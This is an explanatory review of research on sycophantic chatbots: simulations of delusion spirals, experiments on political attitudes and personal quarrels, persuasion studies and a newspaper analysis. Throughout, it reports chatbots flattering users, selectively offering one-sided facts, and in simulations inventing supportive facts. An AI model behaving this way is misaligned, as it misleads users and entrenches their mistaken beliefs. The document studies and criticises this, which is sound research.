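A user who is nearly certain of the false claim always states it. If each fact that supports her counts as +1 and each fact against her as −1, the facts from an honest source average −0.2, because only two in five support her. The averages for the two kinds of flattering bot depend on π.

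bot that may invent facts: 1.2π − 0.2

bot limited to the truth, with two facts to choose from: 0.48π − 0.2

If the total from all her sources is above zero, she tends to become surer of her mistake, and if it's below zero, she gradually comes to believe the truth. The table shows the value of π at which the outcome changes.

| Independent facts she hears for each reply from the bot | Bot that may invent facts | Bot limited to the truth |
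|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 42% |
| One | 33% | 83% |
| Two | 50% | Never |

Someone who hears two independent facts for each reply is safe in the long run from a truthful bot of this kind, even if it always flatters. A bot that invents facts can still mislead her if it flatters in more than half of its replies. This calculation gives every fact the same weight. A user who trusts the chatbot more than the newspaper would need more outside facts, and the first row applies to a user who has stopped reading the newspaper.

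Other people are less independent sources if they have been talking to chatbots too. Konigsberg added a friend to the simulation, who talks to the user afterwards and takes what she says at face value. At a π of 0.8, talking to an unwarned user left the friend's average belief in the truth 9.8 percentage points lower than if the user's chatbot had been impartial. With a warned user, the difference was still 9.4 points, although almost no warned users were deluded. Konigsberg concludes that wariness protects the user but not the people she talks to.

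But this measure counts failing to inform the friend as the same kind of harm as misleading him. A warned user who distrusts her chatbot stays near 50 percent and has little to pass on, so her friend learns less than he would have from someone with an honest source, but she hasn't spread a delusion to him.

The simulated user also has to choose between two claims and starts with no opinion. Having no opinion makes her easier to mislead. If she started 90 percent sure of the truth, she would need 17 net confirmations of the false claim instead of 12, and at first she would give the bot something false to confirm in only one round out of ten. Chandra and colleagues report that a higher starting belief in the truth makes spirals rarer but leaves the differences between the bots much the same.

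Having only two claims matters less for the basic result, since the proof by Batista and Griffiths allows any number of hypotheses. But it leaves out that people often change a practical question instead of answering it. A resident who hears that closures helped cafés and hurt furniture shops may settle on closing the street at weekends. Counting facts for and against a full closure would not capture this. Batista and Griffiths also note that their puzzle was abstract and had low stakes. People hold political and social beliefs more firmly, which could make those beliefs harder to shift, but chatbots may be more careful not to offend on such subjects, which could strengthen the effect.

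The result depends most on whether the chatbot also volunteers facts against the user's view. In the simulations, the bot could be selective because it had two facts each time and reported only one. If it had reported both, the user would have learned the truth twice as fast as from an impartial bot that reported one.

A chatbot that always gave one fact on each side would prevent spirals too, but the two facts would cancel out, so the user would stay at 50 percent for ever even though the evidence favours the truth by three to two. Ordinary chatbots do raise points against their users' views. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the number puzzle as a reason for concern about confirmation bias, but they think their own evidence should ease such worries.

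## Experiments with chatbots instructed to agree

Unlike the simulated user, real people seldom follow Bayes' rule and often come to a chatbot with an opinion. To study how agreement affects them, researchers have mostly told a chatbot how to respond, randomly assigned people to different versions of it, and asked for their views right after the conversation. This design isolates the effect of the chatbot's stance well, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which versions are compared.

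### Political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, is the main evidence on political attitudes. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up of each in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, the researchers divided 1,083 Americans among four versions of a chatbot running GPT-4o. Participants rated their agreement with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with the chatbot.

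- The agreeing chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control.
- The disagreeing chatbot had instructions to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- The baseline chatbot discussed gun control without any such instructions.
- The control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats.

The control group also chatted with a chatbot, but about pets instead of gun control. A difference between this group and the others could therefore come from the chatbot's replies or just from spending a few minutes putting one's opinion into words.

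The agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, according to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the pet group. The baseline chatbot didn't raise extremity significantly, although the researchers had expected it to. (Iyer doesn't say which experiment these figures come from, but the first is the likeliest, since it used GPT-4o.)

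If both extremity figures are differences from the pet group, people who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended about five points more extreme than people who talked to the disagreeing one. Nearly half of that gap came from the disagreeing chatbot moving people towards the middle.

An effect of 2.68 points is small. If participants rated gun control from 0 to 100, extremity could run from 0 to 50, and the agreeing chatbot moved people by about 5 percent of that range. If the researchers rescaled extremity to run from 0 to 100, the chatbot moved people by less than 3 percent. Both figures are smaller than the effect of like-minded discussion in Brauer and colleagues' first experiment, which was about 7 percent of the range.

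The gap between agreement and disagreement in Rathje and colleagues' study still looks larger than the 1.4 points that Kim and colleagues found when both chatbots spoke for the participant's own party. (If Rathje and colleagues did rescale extremity, their gap would be about 2.5 points on Kim's scale.) The gap may be larger because Rathje's chatbots disagreed more firmly. They were instructed to question participants' beliefs, whereas many participants in Kim's study didn't notice the disagreement.

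The result for the baseline chatbot is harder to interpret. Iyer takes it to mean that GPT-4o didn't behave sycophantically without the instruction to agree. But GPT-4o might have agreed with people and told them enough about the other side to cancel the effect. A rise that isn't statistically significant also doesn't show that there was no rise. Testing whether the instruction made a difference would require comparing the agreeing chatbot directly with the baseline, because the agreeing chatbot can differ significantly from the pet group, and the baseline not, without the two chatbots differing reliably from each other.

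The second experiment repeated the first with a newer model, GPT-5, and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Rathje and colleagues write that, across all three experiments, agreeing chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing ones made them less extreme and less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same results more cautiously. They read the paper as finding that standard models had no effect, and say that chatbots with explicit instructions "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

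### Agreement with and without facts

In the first two experiments, nothing stopped the agreeing chatbot from adding facts that supported the user. Its effect could have come from the approval, the facts or both. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and chatbots running GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, separated them. It dropped the baseline chatbot and split each of the other two into a version that provided facts and one that only validated or disagreed. To someone who wants Main Street closed, the four versions might have replied as follows. (These replies are invented.)

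| | Without facts | With facts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | "You're right, and it makes complete sense that you feel this way." | "You're right. The street would be quieter, and people on foot stop at shop windows more often." |
| Disagreeing | "I'm not sure I agree. Have you asked yourself whether you're being fair to drivers?" | "I'm not sure I agree. Some of the traffic would move to the streets behind." |

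The chatbot that agrees without facts comes close to an affirming paraphrase. The one that agrees with facts combines approval with one-sided support.

When the chatbots gave facts, people who used the agreeing version ended up with more extreme views than people who used the disagreeing one. Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided facts, rather than the validation, changed how extreme and certain people were, and that people enjoyed the validation.

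The arguments theory of group polarization predicts this pattern, because a chatbot that gives no facts tells people little that is new. The theory also explains why a chatbot that disagreed without giving facts moderated people's views no more than one that agreed with them.

The result for certainty is more surprising, because repeating a view and having it approved could plausibly have made people more certain without making their views more extreme. In this experiment certainty, like extremity, seems to have depended on facts. This may be because people don't count a chatbot as someone who shares their attitude, or because a short conversation gives them too little chance to repeat themselves.

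A chatbot that avoids facts can still do more than echo users by offering arguments, for instance that residents have a right to a quiet street. If the agreeing version did this, it gave people more than an echo would have, yet it had no more effect than the disagreeing version. In that case, the result is stronger evidence that an echo has little effect.

But this compares the agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one, and both could have moved people in the same direction. Here are two invented sets of results, each showing how much more extreme people became than the pet group did.

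| | Agreeing, no facts | Disagreeing, no facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither chatbot has any effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both get people to restate their views | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The second row is plausible, since repeating one's own view can make it more extreme whatever the partner does. The absence of a gap therefore shows only that approval had no more effect than bare disagreement, not that it had no effect. The baseline chatbot in the first experiment also got people to discuss gun control and didn't make them significantly more extreme, which is some evidence against an effect of repetition. But it may also have given them opposing arguments, which would have hidden such an effect.

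The conclusion also has a statistical problem. If the gap between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots were 4 points with facts and 2 without, each with a margin of error of 3 points, only the first gap would be statistically significant. But the difference between the two gaps would be 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the facts might have made no difference. The conclusion is safe if the gap without facts was close to zero, but much less safe if that gap merely fell short of significance. With 1,183 people spread over this many versions, the study could have missed a real but modest effect of validation.

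Sun and Wang's experiment provides some further evidence that agreement alone has little effect. It varied a chatbot's manner and stance separately. The subject was self-driving cars, about which people probably have weaker opinions than about abortion. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, agreement without flattery made people trust the chatbot more but left their attitudes to the cars largely unchanged.

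### Self-image and perceived bias

In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants who had a short conversation about politics with an agreeing chatbot were also more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This effect may not be very robust, because Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect compared with a neutral chatbot in their three-week study of personal advice.

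Participants also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the researchers had fixed the stance of both in advance. Someone who thinks an agreeing chatbot is impartial will give its approval too much weight and assume that it presents a fair sample of the facts. That assumption matters more if facts are what persuade people.

### Personal quarrels

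Cheng and colleagues, who audited how often language models endorse users' actions, also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. The experiments dealt with quarrels rather than politics. A user who asks whether she treated her sister badly can't look up the answer, and the chatbot's may be the only outside opinion she gets.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. In each case, Reddit's readers had blamed the poster, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read one reply, which either affirmed what they had done or said it was wrong, as the readers had. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising.

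In the third experiment, each participant recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how the average ratings of the endorsed group differed from those of the other group.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the style of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
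| Imagined quarrel, varying who supposedly wrote the reply | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are much larger than those on political attitudes. On feeling in the right, they are 17 to 34 percent of the six-point range. The paper also reports them as increases of 25 to 62 percent, but percentage increases don't mean much for a rating that starts at 1. In an exploratory analysis of messages to the other person, 75 percent of people whose adviser had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whose adviser had approved.

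The effect on participants' belief that they were in the right was half as large when they discussed their own quarrels as in the first experiment, where they imagined one. People have no long-standing view of an imagined quarrel and may adopt the adviser's, but they know far more than the chatbot about a quarrel they lived through. The live conversations are therefore the better guide to what happens outside the laboratory. However, no outside jury had judged these conflicts, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct.

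To see whether the effect could be weakened, one of the first two experiments varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. Neither significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the reply more and rated it higher when they thought a person had written it, but its approval had no more influence on them than when they thought an AI had written it. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them.

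Approval had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. This fits the idea that users are misled because they overrate the chatbot's independence. But people may have called the adviser objective because they found its reply convincing.

The replies about quarrels differed in content as well as in whose side they took, which may explain why these results differ from those of the third political experiment, where agreement and disagreement without facts made no difference. Replies that took the user's side were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Users may also learn more from a verdict on a quarrel than from one on politics. People already know that many others support gun control and many oppose it, so one more opinion adds little. Someone who has told nobody about a row with her sister doesn't know what an outsider would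 think, so she may take "you did nothing wrong" as an outsider's view.

### Compared with a neutral chatbot

All three of these experiments compared approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Their results therefore show that it matters whether an adviser takes the user's side or criticises her, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the approval and how much from the criticism. They also cannot show what effect the chatbot had compared with not asking one, an objection that Conlon and Schwardmann raise too.

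Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot in their preregistered study of 1,099 people. They found that discussing a conflict with an agreeing chatbot did not give people a worse opinion of the person they had quarrelled with. After one conversation, people with the agreeing chatbot were no more inclined to blame the other person than people with the neutral one, and no less able to take that person's perspective.

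The study was probably large enough to detect effects as large as those Cheng and colleagues reported. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the effects in their live conversations were about 0.6 standard deviations for feeling in the right and about 0.26 for willingness to repair. A study that splits 1,099 people evenly between two chatbots has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations and would almost certainly detect one of 0.26.

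One explanation for the conflicting results is that the two studies measured different things. A person can feel more in the right without blaming the other party more, if she decides that nobody was at fault. Another explanation is that disapproval caused most of the effect in Cheng's experiments, by making people reconsider. A third follows from Cheng's remark about neutral replies. If people hear approval in them, both of Ibrahim's chatbots would have seemed to approve of the user, and comparing them would miss an effect they shared.

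The last two explanations have different consequences. If most of the effect came from disapproval, an agreeing chatbot leaves people roughly where they were, and they only miss a useful challenge. If people also take neutral replies as approval, even a neutral chatbot may make them surer that they were right. Testing which explanation is right would require a group that answered the same questions about a quarrel without using a chatbot.

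Another of Ibrahim's experiments bears more directly on whether echoing entrenches beliefs. In it, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeing or a neutral chatbot and rated the support it gave them. The agreeing chatbot scored 0.39 standard deviations higher for providing certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next, but no higher for providing information or new perspectives. However, participants were rating the chatbot's help, not the strength of their beliefs. In the three-week study, people were no more certain of their own perspective with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one.

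### How closely the instructed chatbots resemble ordinary ones

Giving a chatbot instructions makes an experiment cleaner, but a chatbot told to validate everything may be more one-sided than any the public uses. Cheng and colleagues checked this for their live conversations about personal quarrels. They found that their agreeing chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and that their disapproving chatbot was the unusual one.

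A more recent experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart also suggests that ordinary chatbots are similar to agreeing ones when the subject is personal. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee 2026, in Korean) describes how 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them or a popular model with its default settings. People with the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed messages. The default model was similar to the affirming one in how much people liked it, enjoyed the conversation and put thought into it. However, none of these outcomes is a change of belief, and a chatbot can feel as pleasant as an agreeing one without having the same influence.

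On politics, by contrast, the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues found a statistically significant increase in extremity with the agreeing chatbot but not with the baseline one. Developers may have trained their models to be more even-handed on gun control than on a row between friends. Results from one kind of subject may therefore not apply to the other.

### Changing one's mind afterwards

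All these experiments measured people's attitudes within minutes of a short conversation, so any change they found may soon fade. People may also adjust their answers without changing their minds. For example, someone who rates her support for gun control at 80 and then hears for several minutes that her reasoning is excellent may feel that she is expected to give a slightly higher number when asked again. But short conversations could also understate the effect of talking to an agreeable chatbot every day.

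None of the experiments on political attitudes or quarrels tested entrenchment directly, by giving people new evidence after the conversation. Another study by Ibrahim and colleagues hints at what might happen. They asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with an agreeing or a neutral chatbot, and then to think about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (by 0.26 standard deviations), and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (by 0.18).

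This differs from the routes to entrenchment considered so far, in which people resist objections. Here a belief can survive because its holder never hears any. Someone who thinks the subject is closed may not ask a friend, who might have pointed out what the chatbot left out. The effects are small, though, and the study recorded only what participants expected, not whether they later had the conversation.

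In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants prepared for an online discussion of a social issue by talking it over with a chatbot that consistently supported their arguments, consistently opposed them, or presented both sides. Each participant then discussed the issue by text with another person.

The researchers had expected both the supportive and the opposing chatbot to shift opinions, and the balanced one to have little effect. But people who had prepared with the opposing chatbot were significantly more likely to change their initial opinion than those in the other two groups, although they trusted it less. Those who had prepared with the supportive chatbot used more agreeable expressions towards the other person in the discussion that followed. This is some evidence that their views had not hardened,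 but they may have picked up the chatbot's manner, and people can be very polite while refusing to change their minds.

The experiment can't settle whether supportive chatbots make people less open to what others say. Everyone talked to a chatbot before the discussion, so the baseline was a balanced chatbot rather than no chatbot. The other person's arguments also varied between conversations. With about 28 people in each group, the share who changed their minds would have to differ by roughly 26 percentage points between two groups to be distinguishable from chance. The supportive chatbot could therefore have made many people harder to persuade without the study detecting it.

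## Experiments comparing an ordinary chatbot with none

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot in an experiment with 1,510 American adults. The chatbot mostly supported the user's view, but it brought the views of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

### Thirty decisions

The participants made decisions instead of stating opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann took the 30 decisions from an earlier study by Enke and three other economists, so they couldn't pick them to suit a particular result. Seven had a correct answer, such as the tax a person owes on a given income. Most of the others depended on what the participant wanted or expected. For example, people decided how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10 percent inflation. Most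 of the decisions could affect participants' pay.

Each participant faced ten of the decisions. They read a description, said which of two options they leaned toward, and then continued in one of three randomly assigned ways.

- With no chatbot, they went straight to their final choice.
- With the baseline chatbot, they first talked for two and a half to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which had instructions to be friendly and keep its replies to about two sentences.
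- With the more sycophantic chatbot, they had the same kind of conversation, but one extra instruction told the model to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Everyone went through each of these three or four times.

In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger, who would receive double the amount. The money had a 10 percent chance of getting lost on the way. Participants first said whether they leaned towards sending "a substantial amount" or "little or nothing". These invented averages show how a chatbot might change what the two groups then sent.

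| | Leaning towards a lot | Leaning towards little | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | $2.00 | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| Baseline chatbot | $1.90 | $0.90 | $1.00 |

Conlon and Schwardmann call this gap polarization. A chatbot that pushed everyone further in the direction they already leaned would widen it. To compare tasks measured in dollars, hours or percentages, the researchers divided each gap by the standard deviation of choices among people who had no chatbot. If that standard deviation were $1 here, the chatbot would have narrowed the gap by 0.2 standard deviations.

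### The gap narrowed

In each task, one of the two leanings pointed to a higher number, and people who chose it count as "leaning up". The table gives averages over all 30 tasks, with changes measured in standard deviations.

| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the considerations it raised that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the choices of people leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
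| Change in the choices of people leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between them | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so three minutes with the baseline chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth. The baseline chatbot was clearly sycophantic by the researchers' measures. It gave more support than opposition in 28 of the 30 tasks, and in every task it tended to agree with users and flatter them.

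Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed the narrowing but didn't widen the gap. The 95 percent confidence interval for the last figure runs from about −0.10 to +0.04, so if the more sycophantic chatbot pushed people apart on average, it did so only very slightly. The average combines different results from two models. With the extra instruction, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, while with GPT-5.2 the gap was 0.05 wider, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

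The baseline result held across most of the tasks, not just a few unusual ones. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30, and in ten of these the change was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10). Only one change in the other direction met that threshold, in a task about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Among 30 tasks, chance alone would produce one or two such results in each direction, so the coffee result may be due to chance, but ten results in the same direction are too many to attribute to chance alone.

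Conlon and Schwardmann also report that the effect didn't differ significantly between kinds of decision, including moral and non-moral ones, but this doesn't show that it occurred in each kind. For decisions with a moral or social side, their estimate was −0.07, with a confidence interval from about −0.21 to +0.07, so the baseline chatbot may have had no effect on them. Such decisions resemble the opinions that people worry about chatbots entrenching more than tax bills do.

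Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described the design to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked what a sycophantic chatbot would do to the gap. Of these, 82 percent predicted that it would widen the gap. Only six experts predicted the actual result, which was that the chatbot narrowed the gap but its sycophancy made the narrowing smaller. The survey answers the objection that the researchers had chosen decisions in which nobody would have expected harm.

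### Surer of a more moderate choice

After choosing, participants answered two questions about certainty. For example, someone who had sent the stranger $1.20 would say how certain she was that the best amount for her was within ten cents of that, and then how certain she was that it was below $1.50 rather than above. The first answer measures her confidence in her exact choice, and the second measures her confidence about which side of $1.50 is better for her.

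The next table compares both chatbots with no chatbot, again in standard deviations. The third row applies the gap measure to the second question, so a positive figure means people who leaned in opposite directions became more certain that their own side was right.

| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the exact choice, when there was a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
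| Certainty about the exact choice in other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Gap in confidence about which side was right | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, when there was a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |

People who used the baseline chatbot moved towards the middle and became more certain of their new positions, like the user in the earlier example who settles on closing Main Street only at weekends. Some of the added certainty was justified, because people also made smaller errors on the questions that had correct answers.

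Users of the more sycophantic chatbot made about the same choices as they would have without it, but they were more confident that they had been leaning the right way. They were also more confident in their exact choices, although their accuracy did not improve significantly. (The difference in accuracy between the two chatbots was only marginally significant.) The rise in confidence is an indirect sign of entrenchment, which makes this chatbot more worrying than its effect on choices suggests. However, the experiment didn't test whether participants resisted new evidence.

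### Why a sycophantic chatbot might moderate people

Conlon and Schwardmann think people usually know the case for their own leaning and have neglected the case against it. If so, people learn more from a point against their leaning than from one for it, and a chatbot can move them towards the other side even if most of its points support their own.

Ana, from the earlier example, knows two arguments for closing Main Street (less noise and a safer crossing) and one against it (deliveries), so her balance is +1. Suppose a chatbot raises five points. Three favour the closure, but she already knows two of them, so only cleaner air is new to her. The other two, displaced traffic and the effect on people who can't walk far, are against the closure, and both are new to her. She now knows three arguments on each side, so her balance has dropped to 0 even though 60 percent of the chatbot's points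 supported her view.

The effect on choices disappeared when about 77 percent of the considerations were supportive and 23 percent were not. If nothing else in the conversation mattered, a rough estimate is that one contrary point had as much influence as more than three supporting ones.

One of the published conversations shows how this could work. A participant was leaning towards taking on many tedious counting jobs at 25 cents each. The chatbot said that the money could add up, but warned that such work often feels longer than people expect. It then calculated that 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5. The participant, who couldn't back out later, committed to ten.

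Several results fit this explanation. The gains in accuracy suggest that people learned something. The share of supporting considerations predicted the change in the gap better than the chatbot's agreement or flattery did. When that share was ten percentage points higher, the gap was about 0.11 standard deviations wider, or 0.07 counting only the chatbot's first replies to standard openings, which users couldn't have influenced. But the researchers didn't record which considerations participants already had in mind, so they can't show directly that the contrary ones were new. They also suggest that a little flattery may make people more willing to listen, and that users may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise.

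The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less than the baseline chatbot did, which suggests that the narrowing didn't come from sycophancy backfiring, with people noticing the flattery and reacting against it or thinking again. The baseline chatbot had much the same effect early in the session as late, which is evidence against the explanation that it seemed critical by contrast with the more sycophantic one.

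The gap may also have narrowed because people with a chatbot spent more time on each decision. Conversations with both chatbots lasted about three minutes, but only those with the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap, so what the chatbots said mattered. Time could still have mattered too, if three minutes of thought narrows the gap and the more sycophantic chatbot widened it again. The best evidence against this is that the gap narrowed no more in tasks where people took longer to decide. A control group that spent three minutes thinking alone would have shown whether time by itself narrows the gap.

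Random changes of mind are harder to rule out as an explanation. Three of the 30 tasks had only two options, such as voting or not voting. Someone who leans towards voting and would have voted can only change in one direction, so anything that makes people less consistent will narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' certainty about which option was right, the overall narrowing fell from 0.22 to 0.14 standard deviations. As much as a third of the overall narrowing may come from how those three tasks measured choices. The rest is still clearly different from zero, and random changes of mind wouldn't have made people more accurate.

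### How far the result reaches

The conversations were short, about nine messages in all, and concerned decisions that most participants had never faced before. Someone who has just said she leans towards the savings account has little invested in that view, whereas someone who has opposed abortion for twenty years has heard most of the arguments on the other side. A chatbot can offer her fewer points she hasn't considered, and she would have more to lose by agreeing with the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity or self-image. The nearest evidence is from Rathje and colleagues, whose baseline chatbot didn't significantly change how extreme people's views on gun control were.

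How the conversations started may also have mattered. The researchers supplied an opening message that described the decision and the user's leaning, and participants sent it unchanged 86 percent of the time. The message for the savings decision called the stock fund "higher-return but riskier", which gives a point on each side. Real users write their own openings, and someone who begins with three reasons for her view and asks for help defending it gives a chatbot much more to echo and may never ask about the other side.

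The choice of models matters less. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but about two-thirds were less one-sided than the baseline chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. If the share of supporting considerations is what matters, most other assistants should moderate people at least as much. (Participants also slightly preferred the baseline chatbot to the more sycophantic one.)

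The result doesn't seem to depend on inexperience with chatbots either. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI tools at least weekly, and by 0.10 among people who used them less. Because this compares different kinds of people, it doesn't show that regular use makes anyone more open-minded.

### A pull towards the chatbot's own position

The gap between people with opposite leanings may also have narrowed because the chatbot drew all of them towards the same answer, whether or not it was a good one. If one resident rates the Main Street closure at 90 and another at 20, and each moves a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's position, the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 56, whatever that position is.

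| | Supporter | Opponent | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 20 | 70 | 55 |
| After talking to a chatbot at 60 | 84 | 28 | 56 | 56 |
| After talking to a chatbot at 0 | 72 | 16 | 56 | 44 |

Both chatbots close the gap by the same amount, although the second is wholly against the plan and makes the opponent more extreme. A narrower gap therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is balanced. The gains in accuracy show that Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved in a good direction on tasks with a correct answer, but the other tasks had no correct answer to check against. In one of those, a participant was leaning towards putting little of her $3 into a shared fund. The chatbot suggested a compromise of 40 to 50 percent, and she put in $1.61. She may have learned something from the conversation or just taken the suggestion.

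Chatbots can have this effect without trying to persuade anyone, as Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*. They first had 31 language models answer survey questions as if they were American voters. Many models that looked moderate overall gave strongly liberal answers on some issues and strongly conservative answers on others. In early 2025, the researchers asked 1,500 people four policy questions each. For each question, they randomly decided whether the person would first talk to a chatbot, which used a model with extreme views on that topic.

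People who had talked to the chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing. Participants hadn't seen the model's own answer. About two-thirds of their messages asked for information, and only 3.5 percent asked for the model's position. The effect was no smaller among people who followed politics closely, although the researchers had expected it to be.

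This comparison has the same weakness as the previous one, but it's more serious here. People without a chatbot typically spent 16 seconds on a question, while people with one had to spend at least three minutes. Longer thought could have moved opinions by itself, though it's not obvious why it would move them towards the views of whichever model the researchers had picked. The researchers also recorded only whether two answers matched, so the result doesn't show how far people on each side moved. Choosing models with extreme views probably made the effect larger than it would be with a typical assistant.

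Chatbots can move people's views further when instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models arguing for a set position, then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved about 9 points further towards the chatbot's position than people who had no such conversation, and those who had disagreed with it at the start moved about 15 points further.

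The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well than giving information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. In the first experiment, people who talked to GPT-4o had kept between 36 and 42 percent of the change in their views a month later.

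These results support one part of Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation, that information from the other side changes minds even on political subjects. They also fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts, not approval, made people more extreme. People seem to move toward whichever side the information supports, so a chatbot's effect depends largely on which facts it selects.

Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive versions were often less accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because a model that has to produce 25 claims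 in a conversation runs out of accurate ones.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in a companion study in *Nature* with more than 2,000 people, talking for about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But both studies used chatbots instructed to argue for a side. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and may tell a Trump voter and a Harris voter different things.

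### The *Financial Times* analysis

John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, 28 March 2026) suggests that ordinary chatbots moderate political opinion in general. He found that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. They did so even when they knew the user's politics. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines. The analysis used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

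The survey supplied real opinions, but language models played the users who talked to the chatbots, as organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new position by weighting the original view at 80 percent and the chatbot's reply at 20 percent. Rosen-Birch objects that the *Science* study Burn-Murdoch cited in support of this weighting doesn't justify it. The study tested chatbots that were trying to persuade people, and it didn't find that users move a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot tells them.

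The objection is a strong one, because the calculation largely determines the result.

new gap = 0.8 × old gap + 0.2 × gap between the chatbot's two replies

The arithmetic is the same as for the two residents, who started 70 points apart. If the chatbot gives both the same answer, the gap must shrink to 56. If it adapts to them, taking a position of 75 with the supporter and 45 with the opponent, the gap still shrinks, to 62. The gap can widen only if the chatbot's two replies are further apart than the residents' own views. So the analysis does show that chatbots' replies are usually less extreme than the views of committed partisans, but the size of the effect on people is an assumption.

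Rosen-Birch is less fair in claiming that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, since the analysis included chatbots that knew their users' leanings. A later study, *Framing the Narrative* (2026), tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found that their answers shifted towards the user's position when the user stated an ideology. This doesn't contradict the *Financial Times* analysis, because a reply can shift towards a partisan and still be more moderate than she is. But the shift means that chatbots draw people together less than they would if everyone got the same answers.

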